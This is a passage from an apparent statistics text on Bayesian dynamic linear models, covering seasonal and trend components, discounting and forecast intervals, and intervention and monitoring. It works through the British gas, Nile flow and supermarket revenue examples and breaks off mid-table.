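The 1986 totals of 1,163.9, 613.1, 347.4 and 782.8 million therms give a rough idea of the seasonal effects. Their logarithms average 6.50. Suppose the slope was 0.02, between the average quarterly growth since 1960 (0.016) and the growth over the last year (0.026). Subtracting a line with this slope from the logarithms leaves effects of 0.59, −0.07, −0.66 and 0.14, so consumption is about 80% above the trend in the first quarter and about 48% below it in the third. A filter run over all 108 quarters would give somewhat different values.

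### The same season as a sum of waves

Any pattern that repeats every s periods can also be written as a sum of sine and cosine waves, where the rth wave completes r cycles in s periods. Two coefficients set the height and timing of each wave. The rth wave's block of G is a rotation with rows (cos ωr, sin ωr) and (−sin ωr, cos ωr), where ω = 2π/s. F gives weight 1 to the first coefficient in each pair and 0 to the second.

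Quarterly data need only two waves. The yearly wave has two coefficients and the half-yearly wave, which alternates in sign, has one, so there are three numbers, as in the first version. For the 1986 effects, the yearly wave has coefficients 0.625 (cosine) and −0.105 (sine), and the half-yearly wave has −0.035. The first-quarter effect, for example, is 0.625 − 0.035 = 0.59.

The yearly wave alone thus reproduces the seasonal pattern to within 3.5% in every quarter. Dropping the half-yearly wave would remove only one element from the state, which is hardly worth that error. Dropping waves shrinks the state much more when the cycle has many steps. Monthly data have 11 free seasonal effects, and Petris and colleagues find that one or two waves, with two to four coefficients, are generally enough. A yearly cycle in daily data has 364 free effects, and a few waves can replace most of them if the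 pattern follows something smooth such as temperature.

Sharp seasonal patterns need more waves than smooth ones. A shop that closes on Sundays has a weekly cycle with a sudden drop, and the model needs all three waves (six coefficients) to reproduce it. A Christmas peak is better handled as a separate regression effect than with dozens of yearly waves.

Daily data often have both a weekly and a yearly cycle, and the forecaster can add waves for each as long as no wave is given to two components. In hourly data with a daily and a weekly pattern, a 24-hour wave could belong to either. Cho and Matteson show that the sum rule alone does not determine which component such a wave belongs to, but that adding a smoothness penalty on each seasonal component does.

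If the seasonal pattern does not change over time, the version with seasonal effects and the version with waves are equivalent. They differ once the forecaster chooses separate shock variances for the individual effects or waves. Discounting removes this difference as long as all the waves are present, because it inflates the whole variance matrix of the seasonal block by the same factor in both versions.

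### Joining the blocks

The sum of independent DLMs is also a DLM, a result called the superposition principle. To combine the models, the forecaster joins their state vectors end to end, does the same with their F vectors, and places their G matrices along the diagonal of a larger matrix with zeros elsewhere. The evolution variance W has the same block structure.

For the gas series, the state is θ_t = (μ_t, β_t, γ_t, γ_{t-1}, γ_{t-2}) and F is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), so an observation is the level plus the current seasonal effect plus noise. The matrix G is:

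| New value of | μ | β | γ (latest) | γ (one earlier) | γ (two earlier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level μ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope β | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latest effect | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| One earlier | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two earlier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The forecast function gives the point forecast for every horizon k:

f_t(k) = (level) + k × (slope) + (effect of the quarter k steps ahead).

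The rough estimates for the end of 1986 give the state (6.53, 0.02, 0.14, −0.66, −0.07). Multiplying it by G gives a level of 6.55 and a first-quarter seasonal effect of −(0.14 − 0.66 − 0.07) = 0.59.

| Quarter | k | Level + k × slope | Seasonal effect | Forecast (log) | Forecast (million therms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 Q1 | 1 | 6.55 | 0.59 | 7.14 | 1,261 |
| 1987 Q2 | 2 | 6.57 | −0.07 | 6.50 | 665 |
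| 1987 Q3 | 3 | 6.59 | −0.66 | 5.93 | 376 |
| 1987 Q4 | 4 | 6.61 | 0.14 | 6.75 | 854 |
| 1988 Q4 | 8 | 6.69 | 0.14 | 6.83 | 925 |
| 1991 Q4 | 20 | 6.93 | 0.14 | 7.07 | 1,176 |

The last column is the median of the forecast distribution. The mean is slightly higher because a normal distribution for the logarithm is right-skewed on the original scale.

### A discount factor for each component

A single discount factor for all five elements would be simple, but it has a cost that grows with the size of the state. Discounting multiplies the determinant of the variance matrix by 1/δ⁵ at each step, since G itself leaves the determinant unchanged apart from its sign. The update with a new observation multiplies it by V/Q. Once the variances have settled, the two must cancel, so

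Q = V/δ⁵.

With δ = 0.9, the one-step forecast variance Q is 1.69V, so the forecast standard deviation is 30% larger than that of the noise. A monthly model with a trend and 11 free seasonal effects has 13 state elements, so Q is 3.9V and the forecast standard deviation is about double that of the noise.

The data also inform some elements more often than others. Every observation provides information about the level, but only one in four is from a first quarter. With a discount factor δ per step and a cycle of s steps, the information about one season shrinks by a factor of δ^s between its appearances. The effective number of past observations of that season is then about 1/(1 − δ^s).

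| Discount factor | First quarters remembered (quarterly data) | Januaries remembered (monthly data) | Sundays remembered (daily data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.98 | 12.9 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.99 | 25.4 | 8.8 | 14.7 |

A factor of 0.9 may suit a trend, but in monthly data it would make next January's seasonal effect depend almost entirely on the last January or two. Component discounting avoids this by giving each block its own factor. If P_T and P_S are the variance matrices of the trend and seasonal blocks before any evolution noise, their evolution variances are

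W_T = P_T(1 − δ_T)/δ_T and W_S = P_S(1 − δ_S)/δ_S,

with zeros between the blocks. A common starting point is a factor of 0.90 to 0.95 for the trend, 0.95 to 0.98 for the season and 0.98 or more for regression effects. The forecaster then adjusts these by comparing forecasts. Monthly and daily seasonal patterns usually need values near the top of their range.

The factors determine how the model divides up each forecast error. With factors of 0.90 for the trend and 0.95 for the season, a first quarter 10% above the forecast adds about 1.7% to the level and about 1.2% to the first-quarter effect, and the model treats the remaining 7% or so as noise. Next year's first-quarter forecast rises by about 3%, including a small contribution from the slope.

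If the seasonal factor were 0.8, more than 40% of the error would go into the first-quarter effect and only about a tenth into the level. A single cold winter would raise the next winter's forecast by more than 5%. The estimated level would also respond more slowly to real growth, because the seasonal effects would absorb part of that growth.

Tam (2026), in *Bayesian Seasonal Adjustment for Survey Time Series*, gives a real example of noise that looks like seasonal change. Tam models 120 monthly estimates of full-time employment from the Australian labour force survey, which publishes a standard error with each estimate. The model has a local level and a monthly seasonal component, and each month's V_t comes from the published standard error. For comparison, Tam also sets V_t to zero, which approximates X-11, the seasonal adjustment method of many statistical offices. When the model included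 the survey error, the maximum likelihood estimate of the seasonal variance fell to zero, so the apparent changes in the seasonal pattern were largely sampling noise.

In Tam's simulations of a series like the national one, 95% intervals for the trend level contained the true value 94.6% of the time when the model included the survey error and 78.8% when it did not. The comparison is harsh on the second model, because without observation noise every irregularity must be attributed to the trend or the season. An ordinary DLM, which estimates V, would avoid the worst of these errors.

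Scoring a model on the data it was fitted to can also favour a seasonal component that adapts too fast. An example in the *exdqlm* package fits a level and an 11-year cycle to yearly sunspot numbers from 1700 to 1988. The trend discount factor is 0.9 and the seasonal factor varies from 0.85 to 1. The continuous ranked probability score compares the whole predictive distribution with the outcome, and lower is better. It falls steadily from 20.2 for a seasonal factor of 1 to 6.2 for 0.85, the lowest factor tried. But because the scores use the fitted observations, a component can score better by following noise. The package's developers describe the exercise as a screening step, not a test of forecasts. Some of the improvement from faster adaptation may be real, because sunspot cycles vary in length and height.

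### How the forecast variance grows

Repeating the evolution step k times gives the variance of the state k steps ahead:

R_t(k) = G^k C_t (G^k)' + Σ G^j W (G^j)', summed over j = 0, …, k − 1.

The first term is the present uncertainty about the state, carried forward. The second is the noise that will enter on the way. For the trend, the first row of G^j is (1, j), so the variance of the future level is

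C_μμ + 2kC_μβ + k²C_ββ + kW_μ + [k(k − 1)(2k − 1)/6]W_β.

The last term comes from shocks to the slope. A slope shock that arrives j quarters before the target date changes the level on that date by j times its size, so its variance is multiplied by j². The sum of these squares grows roughly as k³/3.

The seasonal part of the forecast variance grows much more slowly than the trend part. Under the sum rule, a shock that raises one quarter's effect lowers the next quarter's by the same amount and leaves the other two unchanged, and this pattern repeats every year. Each full year of the horizon therefore adds 2W_γ to the seasonal part. The forecast variance Q_t(k) is the sum of the trend part, the seasonal part and V, plus a usually small term for the correlation between the blocks.

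| Horizon (quarters) | Multiplier of C_ββ (present slope uncertainty) | Multiplier of W_μ (level shocks) | Multiplier of W_β (slope shocks) | Multiplier of W_γ (seasonal shocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 140 | 4 |
| 20 | 400 | 20 | 2,470 | 10 |

Future slope shocks add nothing to the forecast variance one quarter ahead, but at 20 quarters they add 2,470 W_β. Small errors in W_β therefore have a large effect on long forecasts but little on short ones, and they are hard to detect from one-step scores.

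Petris and colleagues fit two local linear trends to yearly investment in Spain from 1960 to 2000. The first has W_μ = 102,236 and W_β = 321,803. The second has no level shocks and W_β = 515,939. Neither model is better on both measures of one-step error. The mean absolute deviation is 624 for the first and 610 for the second, but the mean squared error is slightly lower for the first. The forecast standard deviations one year ahead are almost equal, at 711 and 718. Five years ahead, the formula above gives standard deviations of about 4,500 and 5,300, a difference of 18%. For the first model, the 95% interval widens from about 1,400 either side of the forecast at one year to about 8,800 at five years.

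Petris forecasts the gas series 20 quarters ahead, and his chart shows 90% limits for the level alone. An energy supplier would need wider limits, because actual consumption also depends on the season and the noise. Petris also calculates the limits as if the estimated variances were known exactly.

### Discounting once or at every step

In the rainfall case, dividing the variance by δ at every step inflated it too much when no data arrived, and the usual remedy was to compute W for the first step and hold it fixed. The gas model shows how much the choice matters for long forecasts. With repeated discounting, the trend variance k steps ahead is

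(C_μμ + 2kC_μβ + k²C_ββ)/δ^k,

which eventually grows faster than any power of k. The table below compares the methods for the gas model, with factors of 0.90 for the trend and 0.95 for the season, and V = 0.002, or noise of about 4.5%. It uses the settled variances and treats the errors in the two blocks as uncorrelated, which changes the results by a few per cent at most. The intervals are centred (in logarithms) on the forecasts made above.

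| Horizon | Q_t(k)/V, W fixed | Q_t(k)/V, δ repeated | 95% interval, W fixed (million therms) | 95% interval, δ repeated (million therms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1987 Q1) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1,137 to 1,399 | 1,137 to 1,399 |
| 4 (1987 Q4) | 1.57 | 1.61 | 765 to 953 | 764 to 955 |
| 8 (1988 Q4) | 1.90 | 2.19 | 820 to 1,044 | 813 to 1,053 |
| 20 (1991 Q4) | 3.58 | 9.91 | 996 to 1,388 | 893 to 1,550 |

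Choosing between a fixed W and repeated discounting makes no practical difference one year ahead. At 8 quarters, repeated discounting makes the forecast interval 7% wider on the log scale, and at 20 quarters 66% wider. Nearly all of the difference comes from the trend. At 40 quarters, the trend variance alone would be about 8V with a fixed W and 187V with repeated discounting.

Repeated discounting adds 36 times as much variance to the trend in the 20th quarter as in the first, although there is no evidence that the trend will change faster by then. Holding W fixed is therefore the better default.

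The narrower intervals may still be wrong. They depend on the drift continuing at its recent pace and on the discount factors suiting a five-year horizon, but forecasters usually tune these factors on one-step errors. The best factor can depend on the horizon, as the inflation case shows. Forecasting from many past dates and computing the coverage separately for each horizon would test the intervals directly.

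### Slopes that fade

Even with a fixed W, a local linear trend gives very wide intervals far ahead, because it lets the growth rate wander without limit. Scott shows this in *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package* by forecasting the S&P 500 share index 360 days ahead from about five years of daily closing values. The interval was so wide that the model gave a small probability to the index closing near zero within the year.

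A damped slope is the simplest remedy. It multiplies the slope by a number φ between 0 and 1 at each step, so the second row of G becomes (0, φ). The forecast level is then

μ + β(1 + φ + … + φ^{k-1}) = μ + β(1 − φ^k)/(1 − φ),

which flattens out instead of rising forever. A slope shock also fades, and it can raise the level by at most 1/(1 − φ) times its size. With φ = 0.8, the multiplier of W_β falls from 140 to 59 at 8 quarters and from 2,470 to 322 at 20 quarters. In the long run it grows in proportion to k, as in a local level model, instead of k³.

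Damping towards zero assumes that growth will stop, which may be wrong for a series that has grown for 26 years. Scott's remedy is the semi-local linear trend, in which the slope returns to a long-run value D:

β_t = D + ρ(β_{t-1} − D) + ω_{β,t}.

The level still follows a random walk around the growing line. The parameter ρ, between −1 and 1, sets how long the slope stays away from D, with values close to 1 allowing long departures. For the S&P 500, the semi-local trend gave point forecasts similar to those of the local linear trend, but with much narrower intervals, which Scott found more plausible given the history of the series. He based this judgement on one series and did not score the intervals against later values of the index.

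For gas, the choice of trend also changes the point forecast. With a current slope of 0.02, the three trends give the following forecasts for the last quarter of 1991.

| Trend | Assumption about growth | Forecast for 1991 Q4 (million therms) |
|---|---|---|
| Local linear | Stays at 2% a quarter | 1,176 |
| Semi-local, ρ = 0.8 and D = 0.016 | Returns to the average since 1960 | 1,107 |
| Damped, φ = 0.8 | Fades to zero | 870 |

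The first and last forecasts differ by more than the distance from the first forecast to the lower end of its 95% interval, computed with W fixed. An interval from a single trend model leaves out the uncertainty about which of these assumptions is right. The 108 observations cannot determine which is right, because growth after 1986 depends on prices, insulation and how many homes have yet to install gas heating.

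The semi-local trend also makes the calculation harder. If ρ is fixed in advance, D can be a third element of the trend state, and the model is still a DLM. If ρ is unknown, the evolution equation multiplies two unknown quantities and the filtering formulas are no longer exact, so the bsts package estimates ρ and D by simulation. Uncertainty about D adds a term to the forecast variance that grows as k², so the intervals, though narrower, still widen without limit. Where unlimited widening is unreasonable, Scott suggests a level that returns to a fixed mean, which makes the forecast variance approach a ceiling.

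### A pace of change that varies over time

All the models so far use the same discount factors or evolution variances for the entire series, an assumption that does not fit the gas data well. Petris and colleagues gave every quarter its own evolution variance for the level, slope and season. They found a fairly stable trend and no outlying observations, but the seasonal pattern changed abruptly several times in the early 1970s. In the third quarter of 1971, the estimated seasonal evolution variance was roughly 80 times its normal value. A constant seasonal discount factor low enough to follow those changes would make the estimates needlessly sensitive to noise in the stable 1960s, while with one that suited the 1960s they would take years to catch up.

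Cho and Matteson's BASTION addresses this problem for the trend and the season together. It starts from a penalized least squares fit, in which the trend and seasonal estimates minimize the squared residuals plus penalties on changes in the slope and on seasonal effects that do not sum to zero. With constant penalties, this is the integrated random walk and seasonal model that Petris uses for gas, because each penalty weight is the ratio of V to an evolution variance.

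BASTION replaces the constant penalties with a horseshoe prior, which gives every shock a standard deviation equal to an overall scale times a local scale for that date. A small overall scale keeps most shocks close to zero. The local scales come from a half-Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed enough that about 6% of them exceed 10. The estimates can therefore stay smooth for years and still follow an abrupt change. Two further terms allow for isolated outliers and for noise whose variance changes over time, so an unusual quarter or a volatile period need not appear as a change in the seasonal pattern.

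Cho and Matteson report more accurate estimates around abrupt changes than existing decomposition methods give. But they decompose a complete series, which is easier than forecasting because later data show whether an odd winter started a new pattern. A forecaster has to decide without those data, and doesn't know the local scale of future shocks. The half-Cauchy prior also has no finite variance, so forecasts made directly from it would be heavy-tailed and lack the forecast variance derived above. Component discounting is still simpler for routine forecasts, and the forecaster can temporarily lower a discount factor when there is reason to expect a change.

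## The drop in the Nile's flow around 1899: sudden change and intervention

The seasonal pattern in British gas consumption changed abruptly in the early 1970s and slowly at other times, and no fixed discount factor suits both kinds of change. The same problem arises in a simpler form with the Nile, where the model needs only a level. The series records the river's yearly flow at Aswan from 1871 to 1970, in units of 100 million cubic metres. The flow averaged 1,098 in the 28 years to 1898 and 850 in the 72 years from 1899, a drop of 23%. Yearly flows have a standard deviation of about 128 around these averages, so the drop is about two standard deviations.

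### How long a smooth filter lags

The usual maximum likelihood estimates for the local level model, which the software company Estima uses in its worked example, are V = 15,099 and W = 1,469.1. With these values, the formula from the rainfall case gives a gain that settles at 0.27. After a sudden shift, each new observation closes on average 27% of the remaining gap between the estimated level and the new one, so 0.733^n of the original gap is left after n years. The estimate closes half the gap in a little over two years and 90% of it in seven to eight.

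| Filter | Gain | Years to close half the gap | Years to close 90% | Extra squared forecast error while the level is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V and W estimated | 0.27 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 15% |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.10 | 6.6 | 21.9 | 5% |
| δ = 0.98 | 0.02 | 34.3 | 114 | 1% |

A high gain makes the level estimate noisier when the true level is constant. The last column gives the resulting error variance as a share of V. It equals A/(2 − A), from the error formula in the rainfall case with W set to zero.

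After the level shifts by J, the squared lags of the forecast behind the new level sum to J²/[1 − (1 − A)²], where A is the gain. A gain of 0.27 instead of 0.10 therefore reduces total squared error by about 190,000 after one drop like that of 1899, but adds about 1,650 a year the rest of the time. The higher gain gives a lower total error if such drops come at least once every 115 years, and the Nile record has one in 100 years.

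### Is the estimated drift only the break?

In the fitted model, the yearly change in level has a standard deviation of √1,469 = 38. A drop of 248 in one year is 6.5 standard deviations, and a change that large has a probability of about one in ten billion. The model can adjust to the drop afterwards, but it represents the drop as a steady decline over several years.

Petris fits a second model in which 1899 has its own evolution variance. The estimated variance for that year is 60,500, and its square root, 246, is almost exactly the size of the drop. The estimate of W for every other year falls from about 1,469 to 0.028, and the estimate of V rises to 16,300. So nearly all of the apparent drift came from the break. Noise this large could still mask a slow drift, but the data can be explained without one.

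Comparing whole models leads to the same conclusion. The online notes *Examples using the Nile river data* use AICc, a version of AIC for small samples in which lower values are better. AICc is 1,313.2 for a constant level, 1,290.9 for a straight-line decline, 1,281.8 for a random walk and 1,283.0 for a random walk with drift. The same formula gives 1,257.9 for two constant levels with a break in 1899, or 1,260.1 if the date of the break counts as a parameter. One extra parameter is too small a penalty for a date picked by looking at the data, but the lead of more than 20 points is large.

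The choice matters most for long forecasts. With the usual estimates, the forecast made in 1970 for 1980 is 798, with a 95% interval from 438 to 1,159. With two constant levels it is 850, with an interval from 598 to 1,102. The second interval is narrower partly because the model with two constant levels assumes there will be no further break. A 1% chance each year of a similar break would add about 600 a year to the variance of the level, less than half the estimated W.

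Breaks distort discount factors in the same way. Oakley (2019), in *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Linear Models*, models the hourly urine output of patients after heart surgery, which can jump when a catheter blocks or a drug takes effect. Tuning on these data gave a discount factor of 0.8 for the level. Oakley calls this a compromise, since abrupt changes pull the factors down. A forecaster who handles breaks separately can keep the factors high.

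### Intervention in advance

A forecaster who knows that a change is coming can adjust the model in advance, which Oakley calls feedforward intervention. Feedback intervention corrects the model after its forecasts have gone wrong. Both are part of what West and Harrison call management by exception, in which the model runs routinely until something unusual happens.

Feedforward intervention changes the prior for the coming period. If the forecaster expects the level to shift by about d, with variance H around that guess, the prior mean and variance become

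a_t + d and R_t + H.

With d set to zero, the level may change in either direction, and H controls how large the change is likely to be. In a larger model, the forecaster can increase the uncertainty of only the components that the event is likely to affect. If an observation gives no information about the future, such as a reading from a faulty gauge, a third option is to treat it as missing and skip the update.

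Petris links the Nile's drop to the dam at Aswan, on which work began in 1898, but this is doubtful because the dam was not finished until 1902. With δ = 0.9 and V = 15,099, the routine prior for the level in 1899 has mean 1,114 and variance 1,770. A forecaster who thought at the end of 1898 that the works might change the flow by a couple of hundred units could add H = 200² = 40,000 to this variance, which would raise the gain from 0.10 to 0.73. After the 1899 flow of 774, the estimated level would then fall to 864, compared with 1,078 without the intervention.

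A very low discount factor for a single period has the same effect. The R package *kDGLM* (dos Santos, Alves and Migon, 2024) allows this, and its guide, *Fitting and analysing models*, shows it on monthly airline passenger numbers. The example adds 100 to every count from the 60th month on and sets the level's discount factor to 0.005 in that month. This multiplies the level's variance by 200, so the model estimates the level almost from scratch.

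### Monitoring the forecast errors

Forecasters who do not anticipate a change have to detect it from the forecast errors. West and Harrison (1986), in *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models*, proposed a scheme that detects poor forecasts, rejects outliers and adapts the model to abrupt changes. It uses a Bayes factor to compare the routine model with an alternative.

Let u be the standardized forecast error, which has mean 0 under the routine model. Menezes (2022), in *Detection of Structural Change in Dynamic Linear Models*, uses an alternative in which u has mean h instead, and the Bayes factor is then

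B_t = exp{½(h² − 2hu)}.

The recommended settings are h = 4 and an alarm when B_t falls below 0.135. With these settings, the two models fit equally well when the error is 2 standard deviations, and the alarm goes off at 2.5. To detect a drop, h is −4.

For 1899, the steps with δ = 0.9 are as follows.

1. The forecast is 1,114 with variance 1,770 + 15,099 = 16,869, a standard deviation of 130.
2. The flow of 774 gives an error of −340, so u = −2.62.
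3. The Bayes factor is exp{½(16 − 8 × 2.62)} = 0.085. This is below 0.135 and is the first alarm since 1871.
4. One odd year cannot show whether the flow is an outlier or the start of a new level, so the forecaster leaves it out of the update. The level stays at 1,114 with variance 1,770.
5. For 1900 only, the discount factor drops to 0.10, which raises the prior variance to 17,703 and the gain to 0.54.
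6. The flow in 1900 is 840, and the estimate falls by 0.54 × 274 to 966. The discount factor then returns to 0.9.

If 1899 had been an outlier, the flow in 1900 would have been near 1,114 and the estimate would have stayed there. All forecasts below are for one year ahead.

| Year | Flow | δ = 0.98 | δ = 0.9 | V and W estimated | δ = 0.9 with monitoring | δ = 0.9, prior widened for 1899 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
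| 1899 | 774 | 1,100 | 1,114 | 1,133 | 1,114 | 1,114 |
| 1900 | 840 | 1,085 | 1,078 | 1,037 | 1,114 | 864 |
| 1901 | 874 | 1,074 | 1,053 | 985 | 966 | 853 |
| 1902 | 694 | 1,066 | 1,035 | 955 | 932 | 860 |
| 1903 | 940 | 1,050 | 999 | 885 | 862 | 815 |
| 1904 | 833 | 1,045 | 993 | 900 | 881 | 844 |
| Mean absolute error, 1900–1904 | | 228 | 196 | 138 | 146 | 69 |

With monitoring, the slow filter adapts about as quickly as the one with estimated variances, and its forecasts are less noisy in years without a sudden change.

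However, the 1899 Bayes factor only narrowly triggered an alarm. The estimate V = 15,099 comes from the whole series, which a forecaster in 1899 did not have. The 28 earlier years give a V of about 18,200, which raises the Bayes factor to 0.22, with no alarm until 1913, the driest year on record. Another common alternative model keeps the mean at 0 but multiplies the standard deviation by k, so it covers both rises and drops. Its Bayes factor is k exp{−½u²(1 − 1/k²)}, which for k = 4 gives 0.16 in 1899, also too high to trigger an alarm.

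The scheme also accumulates evidence over several observations. The cumulative Bayes factor is L_t = B_t × min(1, L_{t-1}), so only evidence for a change carries over. An error of 2.2 standard deviations gives a factor of 0.45, which is not enough to raise an alarm, but three in a row give a product of 0.09, which is. Menezes recommends accumulating evidence over at most three observations.

That does not help with the Nile, because a drop of 248 is less than 2 forecast standard deviations, and with h = 4 an error that small counts as evidence for the routine model. Lowering h to 2 detects the drop even with the larger V, at a Bayes factor of 0.06, but it also raises a false alarm in 1877, when only a single year was dry.

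The method works far better on large shifts. Menezes simulates 100 observations whose mean moves from 100 to 104 and then to 98, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The monitor flags the first observation after each shift, with Bayes factors below 10⁻¹⁵. It also flags the next two, because cutting the discount factor to 0.10 once does not widen the prior enough for shifts of 8 and 12 standard deviations. The example uses *pybats-detection*, a Python package from Murabei Data Science that offers both the automatic scheme and manual intervention.

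*Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix–variate Models* (Billio, Casarin and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential Bayes factors to data that arrive as matrices, and builds the alternative model by power discounting the prior. In *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, Ross (2026) argues that whether a process is in an acceptable state now often matters more than whether it has ever changed. For processes that can recover, Ross derives a running probability that the process is in control. A forecaster faces a similar question after an alarm, since the old level may return.

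### Mixing steady, outlier and level-change models

An alarm forces a yes-or-no decision on weak evidence. Harrison and Stevens's multi-process model avoids this by running several explanations side by side and weighting each by its probability. In a simple version, every year is one of three kinds:

- steady, with the usual variances;
- an outlier, with a much larger observation variance for that year only;
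- a level change, with a much larger evolution variance for that year only.

The forecaster gives each kind a prior probability and updates it with Bayes' rule, using the density that the kind's model assigned to the observation. Each model also updates its own estimate of the level.

Suppose the prior probabilities for 1899 are 0.90 for the steady model and 0.05 each for the outlier and level-change models, with an extra variance of 40,000 for either kind of exception. The outlier and level-change models then give the same forecast distribution for 1899, so that year's flow cannot distinguish them. The flow is six times as probable under either of them as under the steady model. The two models differ in the level they imply for 1900, which is 1,103 for an outlier and 864 for a level change. We can therefore use the flows from 1900 to 1902 to distinguish them, assuming for simplicity that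 those years are themselves steady.

| After the flow of | Steady | Outlier in 1899 | Level change in 1899 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1900 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 1901 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 1902 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

In Oakley's urine data, which have larger jumps relative to the noise, one more observation is enough to tell an outlier from a change in level. After a sudden high reading at hour 25, the level on the transformed scale was −0.79 if the reading was an outlier and 0.18 if the level had changed. The next reading was −0.81, so the high reading was an outlier. After a similar jump at hour 71, the next reading was enough to identify a lasting change.

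The full calculation must allow for an exception in any year, so the number of possible histories triples each year and reaches 59,049 after ten. The usual solution is to merge histories that differ only in the distant past, replacing their mixture of normal distributions with a single normal that has the same mean and variance. This is the closest normal to the mixture by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The filter then carries three normal distributions from year to year. The forecaster still has to choose the prior probabilities and sizes of the exceptions, and a record with few breaks provides little information about them.

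### Judgement and how to check it

One objection to intervention is that it leaves the forecaster's judgement unchecked. A forecaster who can widen a prior or shift its mean at will can also adjust the model until it gives the forecast they want, or dismiss every miss as a special event. The forecasts then no longer test the model, and nobody else can reproduce them.

West and Harrison (1989), in *Subjective intervention in formal models*, reply that a forecasting system includes the people who use the model as well as the model itself. Events can occur that the model's form does not allow for, and a closed model then forecasts badly until it has adapted to the new data. The table above shows how long this adaptation can take.

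A formal intervention is a probability statement made before the outcome, so it can be scored. The forecaster can run the routine model alongside and compare the two models' log predictive scores. For 1899, the widened prior made the observed flow six times as probable as the routine prior did. If the flow had exactly matched the routine forecast of 1,114, the routine prior would have made it 1.8 times as probable as the widened prior would have. Over many interventions, these ratios show whether the forecaster's judgement improves the forecasts.

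This check works only if the forecaster records every intervention and its reason before seeing the outcome. It also penalizes overconfidence only slowly. If the forecaster lowers the mean by 200 without adding variance and the flow does not change, the filter with δ = 0.9 takes more than six years to halve the resulting error. The forecaster should therefore add variance when shifting the mean.

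Automatic monitoring also requires judgement, because someone has to choose h, the threshold and the emergency discount factor. For the Nile, these choices determine whether there is an alarm in 1899.

### Priors that allow rare large jumps

Another approach is to keep a single model and change the distribution of the shocks. Normal shocks with a constant variance are either all small or all fairly large. The horseshoe prior, used for seasonal patterns in the gas case, allows many tiny shocks and a few huge ones. With an overall scale of 5 units of flow, half of the yearly changes in the level are below about 3 units, but one in a hundred exceeds 248. A drop like the one in 1899 would then happen about once in a century, rather than being nearly impossible.

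Cho, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *dsp*, present an R package that builds on this idea with the dynamic shrinkage process. The change in the level, ω_t, is normal with variance exp(v_t), and the log-variance v_t follows its own equation:

v_t = m + φ(v_{t-1} − m) + η_t.

Here m sets the typical size of a change, and η_t comes from a heavy-tailed distribution that occasionally makes v_t very large. With φ = 0 and the package's default priors, this is the ordinary horseshoe. A positive φ makes another large change more likely in the year after a large one. That suits a series with turbulent periods, but after a single clean break like the Nile's it adds some uncertainty to the following years.

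The package also includes a model for detecting breaks, ABCO (Adaptive Bayesian Changepoints with Outliers). It lets φ take a different value after any change above an estimated threshold. It can also add a term for isolated outliers, which is off by default, and let the noise variance change over time. ABCO thus separates the same three cases as the multi-process model, but with a continuous range of jump sizes instead of one fixed size for each kind. Modelling first differences is the better choice for a series like the Nile's, because it favours a level that is constant between jumps. The default, second differences, favours straight-line trends.

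The updating formulas no longer hold, so the package estimates everything by simulation, with 6,000 iterations by default, and has to repeat this whenever a new observation arrives. The extra computation is an obstacle when forecasting thousands of daily series, though not for a single yearly one.

At the end of 1899, it is impossible to tell from the single low flow, whatever the prior, whether it was a dry year or the start of a new level, just as with an odd winter in the gas series.

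## Weekly supermarket revenue: price and promotion effects that change

The Nile model has no predictors, so a forecaster can only react to a change or guess that one is coming. A supermarket chain sets its own prices and promotions and knows many of them weeks ahead. *Multivariate Dynamic Modeling for Bayesian Forecasting of Business Revenue* (Yanchenko, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) uses this information to forecast weekly revenue at a large American grocery chain.

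The data cover two calendar years and 100 product categories, such as cold cereal and craft beer. The stores in one region form nine groups of nearby stores, so there are 900 revenue series, each 104 weeks long. The forecasts extend 12 weeks ahead because they are used in pricing decisions.

The three promotion predictors are the percentage of a category's items with a temporary price cut, the percentage advertised on the front page of the leaflet, and the percentage on special display at the back of the store. Each gives more weight to items that customers have bought more often. A fourth predictor, the net price, is the average price customers pay after discounts.

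### Regression coefficients in the state vector

A dynamic regression is a DLM in which the predictors enter F_t and their coefficients are part of the state vector. With Y_t as the logarithm of revenue, the model for one series is

Y_t = μ_t + s_t + β_{1,t}x_{1,t} + β_{2,t}x_{2,t} + β_{3,t}x_{3,t} + ν_t.

Here μ_t is the level, s_t is a yearly wave with two coefficients, and the x's are the three promotion measures. The weights are F_t = (1, 1, 0, x_{1,t}, x_{2,t}, x_{3,t}). G_t rotates the two wave coefficients and leaves everything else unchanged, so each regression coefficient is a random walk.

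F_t now changes every week, so the same state gives different forecasts for a week with a promotion and a week without one.

Because Y_t is the logarithm of revenue, the coefficients measure proportional effects. If the coefficient on temporary price cuts is 0.5, raising the share of discounted items from 10% to 30% adds 0.1 to Y_t, which increases revenue by about 10.5%. If the predictor is the logarithm of the price, its coefficient is an elasticity, the percentage change in revenue for a 1% change in price. A price cut raises revenue only if the quantity sold grows by a larger proportion than the price falls. A revenue elasticity of −1 corresponds to a quantity elasticity of −2.

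### One update of a price effect

Suppose a category in one store group usually takes in about $22,000 a week, so its level on the log scale is 10.00. The predictor x_t is the logarithm of this week's price divided by the usual price, and its coefficient has a prior mean of −1.00. The noise variance V is 0.0025, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5%. This week the price is 18% below usual, so x_t = −0.2.

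The forecast of log revenue is 10.00 + (−1.00)(−0.2) = 10.20, or about $26,900. Its variance, Q = 0.0075, is the sum of the variances due to uncertainty about the level (0.0010), uncertainty about the price effect (0.2² × 0.1000 = 0.0040) and noise (0.0025). Actual revenue is $29,400, or 10.29 in logs, so the forecast error is 0.09.

| | Level | Price effect |
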